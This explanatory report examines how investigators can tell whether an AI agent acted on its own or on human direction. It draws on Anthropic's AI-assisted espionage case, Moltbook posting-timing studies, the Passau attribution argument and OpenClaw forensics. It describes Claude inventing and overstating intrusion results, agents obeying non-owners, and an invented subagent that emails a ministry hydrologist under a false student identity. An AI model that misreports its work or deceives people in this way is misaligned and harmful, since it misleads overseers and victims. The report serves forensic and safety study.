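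Anthropic drew a similar inference from the amount of text going in and out of Claude. Claude received large quantities of stolen data and wrote comparatively little, which suggests that it was analysing the data itself instead of explaining it to a person. This is decent evidence that no person read most of the data, but it doesn't show who wanted it.

Outsiders can sometimes detect automation too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that in October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that another group with suspected links to China was using language models. Volexity relied on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, and it warned that no single clue would have been enough. A nonsensical decision is perhaps a little more informative than speed, because it suggests that no competent person reviewed it, but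 it could equally come from a careless operator who approved everything.

### Evidence that Anthropic did not publish

Security researchers criticised the report for giving them almost nothing to check. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, meaning network addresses, file fingerprints and similar details that let other organisations look for the same attackers. He also thought the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public.

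Klein's reply to Beaumont only partly answers the criticism. Indicators help a defender establish that a break-in happened, and perhaps that the same group was behind several of them, but they contain little about how the operator and the model divided the decisions. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for evidence on that point, including prompts, examples of failures and how often people had to intervene. Those details would have let outsiders test the 80 to 90% estimate, but Klein's reply did not cover them.

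Both sides had interests in the argument. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open models out of existence. Graham used the campaign in his testimony to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic already supported.

Academics who doubted Anthropic's 90% figure did not claim that the model had chosen the victims. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, called the case "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She found the figure hard to accept and thought the operation was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan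 University found many details plausible but probably overstated. If they are right, people directed more of the campaign than Anthropic estimated, and the conclusion that people chose the targets would still hold. But the critics had only Anthropic's account, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

Official descriptions also vary. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", while Graham told the same committee it was "largely autonomous". MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's high confidence in state sponsorship.

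Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work or by presenting public information as a discovery. Presumably nobody had asked for this, but it looks more like error than initiative, since false results did not help the goal it was pursuing. Claude's notes form part of the record, so when they report a successful theft, an investigator has to check the tool results or the victim's systems to learn whether it happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation, but does not explain how its staff checked that analysis.

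### How Anthropic now judges autonomy

By September 2026, Anthropic had many more cases to compare. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which varied widely in how they used AI. At one end, people asked Claude for help writing malware. In the middle, a Russian espionage group had Claude run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. At the other end, systems of several agents attacked many victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input.

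Anthropic adds that people have kept the decisions that matter most to them, such as selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from the findings. Knowing which decisions people kept is more useful to an investigator than a percentage. Anthropic also separates autonomy from harm, since several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

Some of the traces that pointed to people in 2025 are also less reliable in newer cases. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen access keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. In such a case, account data leads investigators first to a victim. Anthropic also warns that technical sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because AI gives individuals abilities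 that once required a state's resources.

Another group, whose Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates, let its software widen the list of targets. People supplied the sectors to scan, and each round of findings added targets for the next. The automated work reached foreign governments and diplomatic agencies, but the operators worked by hand only on victims inside China. If a foreign ministry entered the list this way, people had chosen the sector but perhaps not that ministry. The group's target list would then be weaker evidence of human direction than the names that GTG-1002's operators entered themselves.

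## Moltbook: separating agents from their owners by the timing of posts

The researchers who studied Moltbook had only public data, mainly the posts and when they appeared, whereas Anthropic could read what the operators typed in the espionage campaign. Moltbook, a discussion forum laid out like Reddit whose rules allow only AI agents to post, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents there were debating whether they were conscious, publishing manifestos against humanity and recruiting for a crustacean-themed religion, Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". But it was unclear whether the agents had come up with any of this or their owners had told them to post it.

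The security firm Wiz soon gave people reason to suspect that owners were behind some of the posts. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how a faulty setting left the site's whole database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request, because Moltbook did not check whether a model was involved. In Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. Wiz also rewrote a live post as a test. Until Moltbook closed the hole on February 1, a stranger could have changed the text that researchers later collected.

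The ratio of 88 to 1 covers registered agents, most of which seem never to have posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 55,932 agents that had posted by February 10. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents whose profiles linked to an owner's X account, and found 106,916 such accounts by early March, nearly all with a single agent. Although some people may have held several X accounts, the typical active agent probably had an owner with few or no other agents. The open question was how much that owner told it to do.

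### Measuring the rhythm

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it periodically with a "heartbeat". An owner connects the agent to Moltbook by installing instructions that add the site to its routine. Each time it wakes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. In January the instructions called for a visit every four hours or more. Li, of Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent following this routine would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner telling it to post would disrupt that pattern.

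Li measured how regularly each agent posted with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. For example, an agent with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.16 hours, so its coefficient is 0.04. An agent with gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours has an average gap of 5 hours and a standard deviation of about 6.2 hours, so its coefficient is 1.24. (Both examples use the sample standard deviation.) Because the measure is a ratio, an agent on a 30-minute timer and one on a six-hour timer get the same score if their gaps vary by the same proportion.

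Li called agents with a coefficient below 0.5 autonomous, those above 1.0 human-influenced, and those in between unclear. Li excluded comments, because an agent may reply at any moment when another agent mentions it, and classified only agents with at least five posts, which left out 82% of all agents. Li classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

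These labels describe an account over a period of up to two weeks, but an investigator usually wants to know about one act. An agent with 60 regularly timed posts would keep its autonomous label even if its owner had dictated one more in between. The method therefore does not refute the argument in *Behind the Prompt*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, that no outsider can classify a single post.

### What a steady timer produces

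Li assumed that an agent that wakes regularly also posts regularly, but described agents that decide at each wake-up whether to post at all. A short calculation, which Li did not make, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an agent wakes on a fixed timer and posts on a fraction p of its wake-ups, deciding afresh each time. The next post then comes after one interval with probability p, after two with probability (1 − p)p, after three with probability (1 − p)²p, and so on. The average wait is 1/p intervals and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p intervals. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives:

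coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

The length of the timer drops out. Only the share of wake-ups that lead to a post matters:

| Wake-ups that lead to a post | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Autonomous |
| 90% | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| 75% | 0.50 | Unclear, at the boundary |
| 50% | 0.71 | Unclear |
| 25% | 0.87 | Unclear |
| 10% | 0.95 | Unclear |

An agent that no person ever prompts therefore counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. Many agents would post less often than that, because the checklist made posting optional and a visit spent commenting counts as a skipped one. These values also hold only over the long run. An agent with only five posts has four gaps to measure, so chance alone can push it over either boundary.

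The same formula partly supports Li, since the coefficient stays below 1.0 no matter how rarely the agent posts. Skipped wake-ups could account for much of the unclear group, but something else must have made the 54.8% so irregular. Their owners may have caused it, but a change to the timer would have the same effect, and Moltbook changed its timer during the period Li studied.

*Form Without Function* compares archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and finds that on February 5 the site changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every wake-up for two days on the old schedule and five days on the new one would have 12 gaps of four hours and 240 gaps of half an hour. The average gap would be 40 minutes and the standard deviation about 45 minutes, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.12. Li's method would label this agent human-influenced,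 though it only followed its timer and Moltbook's instructions.

Missing data could have a similar effect. Li collected 226,938 posts up to February 10 and described the collection as exhaustive, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had gathered 370,737 by February 8 and estimated that this was about half of the total. An uncollected post looks the same in the data as a wake-up on which the agent stayed silent, so the same formula applies. If Li's data held a random 61% of a perfectly punctual agent's posts, the agent's coefficient would be about 0.62, and Li would have classed the agent as unclear. Nobody knows whether the missing posts were spread evenly among agents. They may have come mostly from a few heavy spammers, in which case they would matter less.

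Li's figures also suggest that the method was not specifically detecting the four-hour heartbeat. An agent that posts at most once every four hours writes no more than six posts a day, but the median autonomous agent wrote 11.3. Many agents in this group must have been on a faster schedule, and some may have been plain scripts with no model making decisions.

Automation can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, and 99 of them had coefficients above 0.7. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Such accounts post in bursts separated by pauses, which produces a very high coefficient even when no person is prompting them. The analysis included comments, which Li left out, so the coefficients are not directly comparable. But one of Li's own examples also suggests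 that irregular accounts can be automated. A group of 118 posts with identical text asking for upvotes came entirely from very irregular accounts, and a script is more likely to produce identical posts than an owner who types each prompt.

### The shutdown as a test

Li could not test the method on agents whose owners' involvement was already known, and looked for indirect support instead. In the abstract of the paper's first version, dated February 7, Li reported that the timing signal agreed with independent signs in the content of posts, the ownership of accounts and the network of agents. Five days later, with more than twice as many posts, the agreement with content and ownership had disappeared. Timing had no significant association with advertising language and similar markers, or with the type of X account behind an agent. Both associations had a strength of 0.04 on a scale where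 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match.

Li argues that timing, content and ownership capture different kinds of human influence. An owner can put an advertisement on a timer, or prompt an agent at odd hours to write something thoughtful. This is plausible, but it means that content and ownership no longer support the claim that irregular posting comes from human prompting. In the revised version, Li bases that claim mainly on a shutdown.

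After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login token before returning on February 3. Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that agents with closely involved owners had come back first because someone was there to log them in.

Li gives conflicting accounts of who had to log in again, which makes this result hard to interpret. In some passages, every agent needed its owner to log in again, and the agents that posted at regular intervals came back late because their owners had to notice the problem first. In another, agents on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human operators did. Li uses this second account to explain why the autonomous share reached 47.9% between February 3 and 6. Li could therefore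 have counted an early return by either group as confirmation.

Some of Li's numbers are also inconsistent. Li reports an overall irregular share of 36.9% in one place and 54.8% in another. The stated times of the shutdown, from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, span about 68 hours, not 44. The 44-hour figure would fit a start on February 1, the date in Li's introduction. Either way, the site should have had no posts or comments on February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments by four busy accounts that day, and Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes a post with that date. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the data work and warned that errors might remain.

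The shutdown may also have distorted the measurement that Li used it to test. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than a second but does not mention discarding the gap that the shutdown left in agents' records. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days before the shutdown and seven days after it, and its owner did nothing except log it in again. Its record would have 60 gaps of four hours and one of 44. The average gap would be 4.7 hours, the standard deviation 5.1 hours and the coefficient of variation 1.1, so the agent would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. With a 68-hour gap, the coefficient would be 1.6.

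If Li left the long gap in the data, the gap alone could produce the 87.7%. Agents that posted within six hours of the restart had probably been on the site before, so their records would contain the gap. Agents that joined later would not have it and would look more regular. Most of the early returners would then look irregular, whoever was running them.

The results for shorter periods fit this explanation. In the three-day windows after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% of agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. Li attributes part of the difference to irregularity that only shows over a longer period. That may be true, but the shutdown and the new timer are both such irregularities, and neither involved an owner deciding what to post.

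### Tracing six viral stories

Li applied the method to the stories that had made Moltbook famous. For each story, Li searched for the first post containing certain keywords, looked up the timing label of the agent that wrote it, and compared how common the topic was before the shutdown and after the restart. Li took a steep fall to mean that the topic had depended on owners who kept prompting their agents about it.

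| Story | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the topic's share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Posts about "my human" | No label | 3.9-fold | Moltbook's own suggestion |
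| Secret languages | No label | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the stories started with a clearly autonomous agent. However, only four of the first posters had a timing label, and 84.7% of the 9,838 agents Li classified were not labeled autonomous. Four agents drawn at random from that group would include no autonomous agent 51% of the time (0.847⁴). The absence of autonomous agents among the first posters is therefore almost no evidence about where the stories came from, even if every label is right.

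The falls after the restart are also weak evidence. Posts about "my human" fell more steeply than posts about consciousness, although Li traces the phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li attributes this fall to the shutdown interrupting the automated suggestions. A fall therefore can't show whether owners stopped prompting or the software stopped making suggestions. Public excitement was also fading, and promotional posts grew from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total, which would shrink the share of other topics.

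In the consciousness story, the first poster's timing may reveal little. Li traces the story to a January 28 post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers such sophisticated writing a sign of careful human composition, though language models routinely produce essays like that. The description seems to match a post by an agent called Dominus, "Error Correction is Everywhere", which Lewis lists among its early posts. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so a program must have submitted it. The owner may still have prompted the post about error correction. But if Dominus was the first poster, its account was running automatically that night, and the irregular timing of its posts is weak evidence that a person was behind this one.

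Li may well be right that people started some of these stories. Wiz showed how easily a person could post as an agent, and some owners wanted attention or were selling cryptocurrency. This evidence does not depend on the coefficient of variation.

### What timing can still show

Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, offers the most direct reply to Li. He agrees that very regular timing is strong evidence of a schedule, since no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But irregular timing does not show human direction, because an automated agent can be irregular for many reasons. Another agent may mention it and wake it early, it may hit a limit on requests and try again later, or its owner may close the laptop or run out of credit.

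*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, using a 20-minute timer. The timer should have woken each agent 504 times, but each completed only about 400 sessions. When sessions ran into technical limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Because they knew exactly which sessions they had started, researchers in their position could also supply the ground truth that Li lacked.

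Lewis goes too far in the other direction by arguing that machine-speed posting rules out a person directing the agent. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody typed them at that speed, but as in the espionage campaign, speed does not show who chose the content. A person could have told the agent what to argue, or written a script that released prepared comments together.

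*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a later study of online markets, uses Li's measure more cautiously, treating regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

Comparing the timing of several accounts can reveal more than the timing of one. Li found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, about a third of all those collected up to February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all of their comments came on a single day. Independent agents would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so some person or group was very probably running the accounts together. It is less certain that one person ran them all, because their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts.

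Because a timer determines only when an agent acts, Li's labels can be wrong. An owner who put a week of prewritten advertisements on a four-hour timer would get a coefficient near zero, while one who typed "post something interesting" at odd hours might get the 1.24 of the earlier example. Li's method would classify the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced, although the model had far more choice in the second case. The agents in the 20-minute experiment worked through a fixed list of seven steps that the researchers had written, so even perfectly regular posting would have been a sign of close direction. Ordinary owners probably vary in how tightly their standing instructions constrain an agent, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes.

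Many owners also keep adjusting their agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners, of whom 50 had changed their agent's setup and 35 did so at least once a week. The sample covers only agents whose posts differed from most others, and fewer than one in five invited owners gave a usable response, so other owners may interfere less. In an interview, one owner described starting an agent on the cost of food and widening its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. A change like that can redirect everything an agent writes without affecting when it posts.

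## The argument that outside observers cannot tell

It may be as hard to infer an owner's role from any other public trace as from an agent's posting times. In *Behind the Prompt*, published in March 2026, Zerhoudi and colleagues at the University of Passau argue that no outsider can tell from a single post whether the agent came up with it or a person ordered it. They call this the agent attribution problem. They think better detection tools would not solve it, because it arises wherever people can instruct agents in private. They use Moltbook as their example, but the argument would also apply to an email or a login.

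### The construction

The paper gives each post a hidden label z, which is 0 if the agent generated the post on its own and 1 if a person directed it. An outsider sees only the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. The paper claims that nobody can work out z for an individual post from this information if owners could have given their agents any private instructions beforehand. Suppose an agent posts a false rumour that a foreign bank is about to fail. The post could look the same whether the agent made up the rumour or its owner privately told it to post it.

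1. Assume that the agent thought of the rumour itself. The post has a certain text, time and community.
2. An owner who wanted the same post could have told the agent in advance to write about that bank, in that community's style, at about that time. The owner could even have dictated the text.
3. The agent would then have published the same post. Other users would have seen no difference, so they would presumably have voted and replied in the same way.
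4. The instruction would sit in the agent's private configuration, where the outsider cannot read it.
5. Everything the outsider can see therefore fits both z = 0 and z = 1.

Most real instructions fall between no direction and full dictation. The paper uses these two extremes as the simplest case and argues that if an outsider cannot tell even them apart, no finer classification is possible. It calls the claim a conjecture and supports it with this construction, not a formal proof.

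*When Agents Talk* similarly warns that harmful posts on Moltbook need not reflect an agent's own intent, because an operator can write manipulation or spam into its configuration files. It also describes the human creator as determining what the agent believes and which topics it takes up. An outsider cannot know this, because a post that looks like obedience could also have been the agent's own idea.

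### Reactions too fast for a person

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception. If an agent responds to a verifiable event that nobody foresaw, and does so sooner than a person could write and send an instruction, the post is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow response is not evidence either way, because the owner may have used the time to step in or may have been asleep.

A response too fast for a human to have directed may still follow an earlier instruction. Suppose the bank's headquarters catches fire, and 40 seconds later the agent posts that the bank started the fire to destroy its accounts. No owner could have read the news, thought of the rumour and typed an instruction in that time. But the owner could have written a week earlier, "Whenever this bank is in the news, say that it is hiding something." In that case the owner chose the goal and the target, and the model chose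 only how to use the fire. Speed is the strongest evidence of the model's own initiative when the event is so unusual that no standing instruction would have covered it.

The record of eudaemon_0, the Moltbook agent whose long comments sometimes arrived within thousandths of a second of each other, raises the same difficulty. Lewis found that it posted mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its regular job was to build a security tool for agents for its user. The user may have told it to promote that subject, or it may have carried the subject over from its work.

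Few posts on Moltbook could pass the test anyway. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes has about a one in 15 chance of waking within two minutes after a random event, and one that wakes every four hours has a one in 120 chance. A mention can wake an agent early, so an investigator could improve the odds by creating the event, for example by mentioning the agent in a post about something the investigator has just made up.

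### What whole populations can show

The paper gives up on judging single posts, but it argues that large groups of agents can still differ in measurable ways. It relies on the Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value. With 18,750 independent agents, for instance, a measured share falls within one percentage point of the true share at least 95% of the time.

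To test the idea, they used 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days. They scored each agent on five weighted account details: a cryptographic link to the owner's outside account (25%); a verified email address (25%); karma, the site's reputation score (20%); the ratio of followers to accounts followed (15%); and the ratio of comments to posts (15%). They then compared the top 40% of agents, which they called high-validation, with the bottom 40%.

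| Measure | High-validation | Low-validation |
|---|---|---|
| "One-shot" agents | 18% | 52% |
| Spread across communities (entropy) | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Burstiness of posting | −0.02 | −0.33 |
| Consistency of style | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average upvotes | 2.71 | 1.73 |
| Average number of communities | 2.31 | 1.15 |

The groups clearly differ, but nobody knew how closely people directed the agents in either one. A verified email address suggests that an owner took some trouble over the account, but that owner might dictate every post or ignore the agent for weeks. The results therefore don't show whether owners of well-kept accounts direct their agents more or less than others do. The paper describes the high-validation group's less regular posting as more spontaneous, whereas Li took irregular posting as a sign of human influence.

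The comparison is also less independent than the paper suggests. It presents upvotes as an outcome that played no part in forming the groups, but it likens karma to Reddit's score of the same name, which comes largely from upvotes. If Moltbook's karma works the same way, agents with more upvotes were more likely to be placed in the high-validation group.

The sorting is still useful. In the paper, a model trained to predict which posts agents would upvote grew less accurate as low-validation agents replaced high-validation ones in its training data. A company that learns from agents' behaviour could therefore filter its data by account details without knowing who directs the agents.

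The researchers also searched the posts for private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity, and found some in 26.8% of them. They treat a leak as a possible sign of human direction, but they don't treat its absence as evidence either way. Even a leak is weak evidence, because an agent could reveal its owner's name in a post the owner didn't direct.

### Possible does not mean equally likely

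The construction shows that an instruction could lie behind any post, but not how often one does. The possibilities include the common case of an owner who types "promote my coin" and the case of an owner who happens to dictate, word for word, an essay the agent would have written anyway. An investigator who treated these as equally plausible would be discarding information.

Forensic scientists face the same problem whenever a suspect offers an explanation that nobody can rule out. In the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, the regulator notes that the mere possibility of an explanation says nothing about how probable the findings would be if it were true. Experts should instead compare two competing explanations using the likelihood ratio. For an agent's act, that would be:

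likelihood ratio = probability of the sign if the model acted on its own initiative ÷ probability of the sign if a person directed the act

A ratio of 1 means that the sign is equally common in both kinds of post, so it doesn't help the investigator tell them apart. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of the posts that agents choose themselves and in 20% of those that people direct, so the ratio is 3. Suppose also that the investigator's prior, or belief before considering the sign, was that 10% of such posts were the agents' own.

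Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, 100 are the agents' own and 900 are directed, and that a certain sign appears in 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900. An investigator who sees the sign is looking at one of 240 posts, 60 of which are the agents' own, so the probability of own initiative rises from 10% to 25%. If the sign is missing, the probability falls to about 5%, or 40 posts out of 760.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 25%. The sign is three times as likely under own initiative as under human direction, but even after seeing the sign, the investigator should consider human direction three times as likely as own initiative. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse how likely the sign is under own initiative with how likely own initiative is given the sign, and the regulator tells experts to guard against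 it in their reports.

| Likelihood ratio | Regulator's description | Prior of 1% becomes | Prior of 10% becomes | Prior of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No help | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | Border between no help and "slightly more probable" | 3% | 25% | 75% |
| 30 | "More probable" | 23% | 77% | 97% |
| 300 | "Much more probable" | 75% | 97% | Over 99% |

Several weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Two independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a 10% prior to 50%. If both signs have the same cause, as when a timer makes an agent post regularly and at night, multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence twice.

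Vink (2025), in *Follow the trace*, applied this method to the Trojan horse defence, in which a suspect blames an intruder or a malicious program for illegal files on a computer. In Vink's invented case, police find 450 illegal documents on Mr X's computer, and he says that someone with remote access must have put them there. An intruder could have produced every trace the police found, but Vink still assigns each kind of activity a probability under both explanations. The probability that Mr X would be using the computer for ordinary purposes around the time of the download is 90% if he was the downloader and 5% if an intruder was, since an intruder would want to stay hidden. Clear proof of such use would therefore have a ratio of 18. The probabilities for copying the files to the home folder are 90% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.8, which would hardly help to tell the two explanations apart.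 The numbers are expert judgements, and Vink advises against reusing them in other cases.

The Passau argument still holds against this objection in a narrower form. The conjecture lets owners give any instructions, and an investigator who knows nothing about which ones they give cannot estimate the denominator of the ratio, so the ratio could be anything, including 1. But ordinary owners do not choose instructions at random, and researchers could learn what they write from surveys or from experiments in which they control the agents. Someone who wants to deceive investigators is a harder case, because that person can find out which signs investigators look for and tell the agent to produce them. Public signs may therefore be some evidence against a cryptocurrency promoter and almost none against an intelligence service that wants an attack to look like a malfunction.

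The prior probability that a model acted on its own initiative is even harder to estimate. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of the simplest tool calls in its API sample and 67% of the most complex, and both figures are probably too high. The gap suggests that the prior should depend on the task. But a person may count as involved just by being present, so these figures don't show what share of acts models chose themselves.

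### What a developer's access to prompts settles

The conjecture assumes that the observer cannot see how an agent is set up, and Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that a platform could partly resolve the problem by disclosing prompts. A developer can often read those prompts already, but has to find the right session first. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose planting a "canary", such as an unusual reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The developer then searches a narrow time window of its logs for the code. A match identifies the account, and the developer can then read its prompts.

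The prompts may be enough to show who chose the target. If the owner of the rumour-spreading agent wrote "say that this bank is failing", a person chose it, but if the owner wrote only "post something interesting" and the record is complete, the model did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, sorts actions into four groups: those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine.

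With a full transcript, an investigator can also ask where a choice came from. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a test set for this task. Each item contains an agent's action, a question about it (such as where one of its details came from) and the earlier step that answers the question. For the rumour, the investigator would ask whether the bank's name first appeared in the owner's message, on a web page or in the model's own text.

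Finding an instruction is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose that when people direct harmful acts, the instruction is missing from the developer's records in 5% of cases. When the model acts on its own initiative, there is never an instruction to find. The likelihood ratio for a missing instruction is then 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, which raises a 10% prior probability that the model acted on its own to 69%. If the suspects have a reason to hide the instruction and are careful enough to keep it out of those records half the time, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability reaches only 18%.

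An owner could hide an instruction in several ways. Chocron and colleagues note that the developer sees only what crosses its own interface, so it misses the operator's other tools and any software that rewrites material before sending it to the model. An owner could plan an operation with one company's model and pass only harmless-looking pieces to another's. An owner could also download a model and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) until it disparages the bank without being told to. If a company then hosts that model, the company's logs would contain the posts but no instruction to write them.

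Scripts cause the opposite error. A program that pastes "keep going" into a session every hour looks like an attentive user, but the person who wrote it decided to send those messages before the agent had done anything and may never have seen the results.

A message labeled as the user's may also come from another agent, since a subagent's transcript can give that label to its parent agent's instructions. If the two agents run on different companies' models, each developer has only part of the chain of messages. The first human message may then exist only on the operator's own machine.

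## OpenClaw agents: evidence on the operator's machine and the Rathbun case

OpenClaw, the free program that runs most Moltbook agents, keeps its records on the operator's own computer. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, forensic researchers Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert worked out what an investigator can recover there. They installed OpenClaw on a test machine and performed one action at a time, such as sending it a message or having it start a subagent. After each action, they copied the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy to see which files changed.

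An investigator with access to the operator's machine can often trace an act back to a person's message, or find that there was none. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer. Shambaugh had only the public traces and, later, an anonymous operator's account of what happened.

### What OpenClaw stores

Nearly all the records are in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the operator's home directory:

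| Record | Contents | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned | The order of events from request to act |
| Session index | A list of sessions, with the parent of each subagent's session | Which agent started which |
| Workspace files | The agent's personality, working rules, heartbeat tasks and notes about the user | Standing direction |
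| Scheduled tasks | Each timed job and the history of its runs | Acts with no human message just before them |
| Configuration and backups | Model, permissions and messaging channels | What the agent could do, and when that changed |
| Runtime log | The start and end of each run and tool call | A check on the transcripts |

The transcripts are the most detailed of these records. If a message came through Telegram, the transcript also keeps the sender's name, account number and the time. Those details matter because OpenClaw agents in the laboratory experiments of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners. An order in the transcript may therefore have come from a real person who had no authority to give it.

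The operator's machine often has less of the model's reasoning than the developer does. OpenClaw stores whatever the provider returns, and the providers of Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted version of the reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but a summary can still leave out the motive an investigator is looking for.

The transcript can also contain much more than the operator saw. With Gemini models, OpenClaw sends only the final answer to the operator's messaging app and keeps the reasoning and tool calls on disk. An operator who replied "great, carry on" may have approved a one-line result without knowing how the agent got it.

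Gruber and Hilgert tested a version of OpenClaw from early February 2026, about the time of the Rathbun attack. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes a newer layout that keeps each agent's sessions and transcripts in one database, though the older files may remain on some machines.

### Tracing a subagent's orders

When an OpenClaw agent starts a subagent, it passes on the task as ordinary text and gets text back, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on agent software that reviews OpenClaw's code. The task then appears in the subagent's transcript as a "user" message.

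Suppose an operator has an agent keep a file on a dam that a neighbouring country is building. A hydrologist at that country's water ministry gets an email from a "student" asking for unpublished flood figures, and investigators trace it to the agent. The relevant records, all invented, are listed here from the email backwards:

| Where | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's transcript | 14:07:40 | Tool call: email the hydrologist under a student's name |
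| Subagent's transcript | 14:06:12 | "User" message: get the unpublished figures, and pose as a student if necessary |
| Session index | | The main session started this session |
| Parent's transcript | 14:06:11 | Tool call: start a subagent, with the same text as its task |
| Parent's transcript | 14:06:02 | Reasoning: the public data is two years old, so ministry staff must have newer figures |
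| Parent's transcript | 13:58:30 | Telegram message from the operator: update the file on the dam |

1. The investigator starts with the email and reads back to the subagent's first instruction. Taken alone, the subagent's transcript seems to contain a person's order to deceive the ministry.
2. The session index lists the session as a subagent's. A field called "spawnedBy" names the parent session.
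3. In the parent's transcript, the investigator finds the call that started the subagent. It contains the task and the identifier of the new session. The task matches the "user" message, so the parent agent wrote the order.
4. The investigator then reads back to the last message from outside. Its Telegram header identifies the operator, who had asked only for an update.

The operator set the goal, but the model chose the ministry and the false identity. If the Telegram message had contained the student story, the same links would have supported the opposite conclusion, because the parent agent would only have passed on a person's order.

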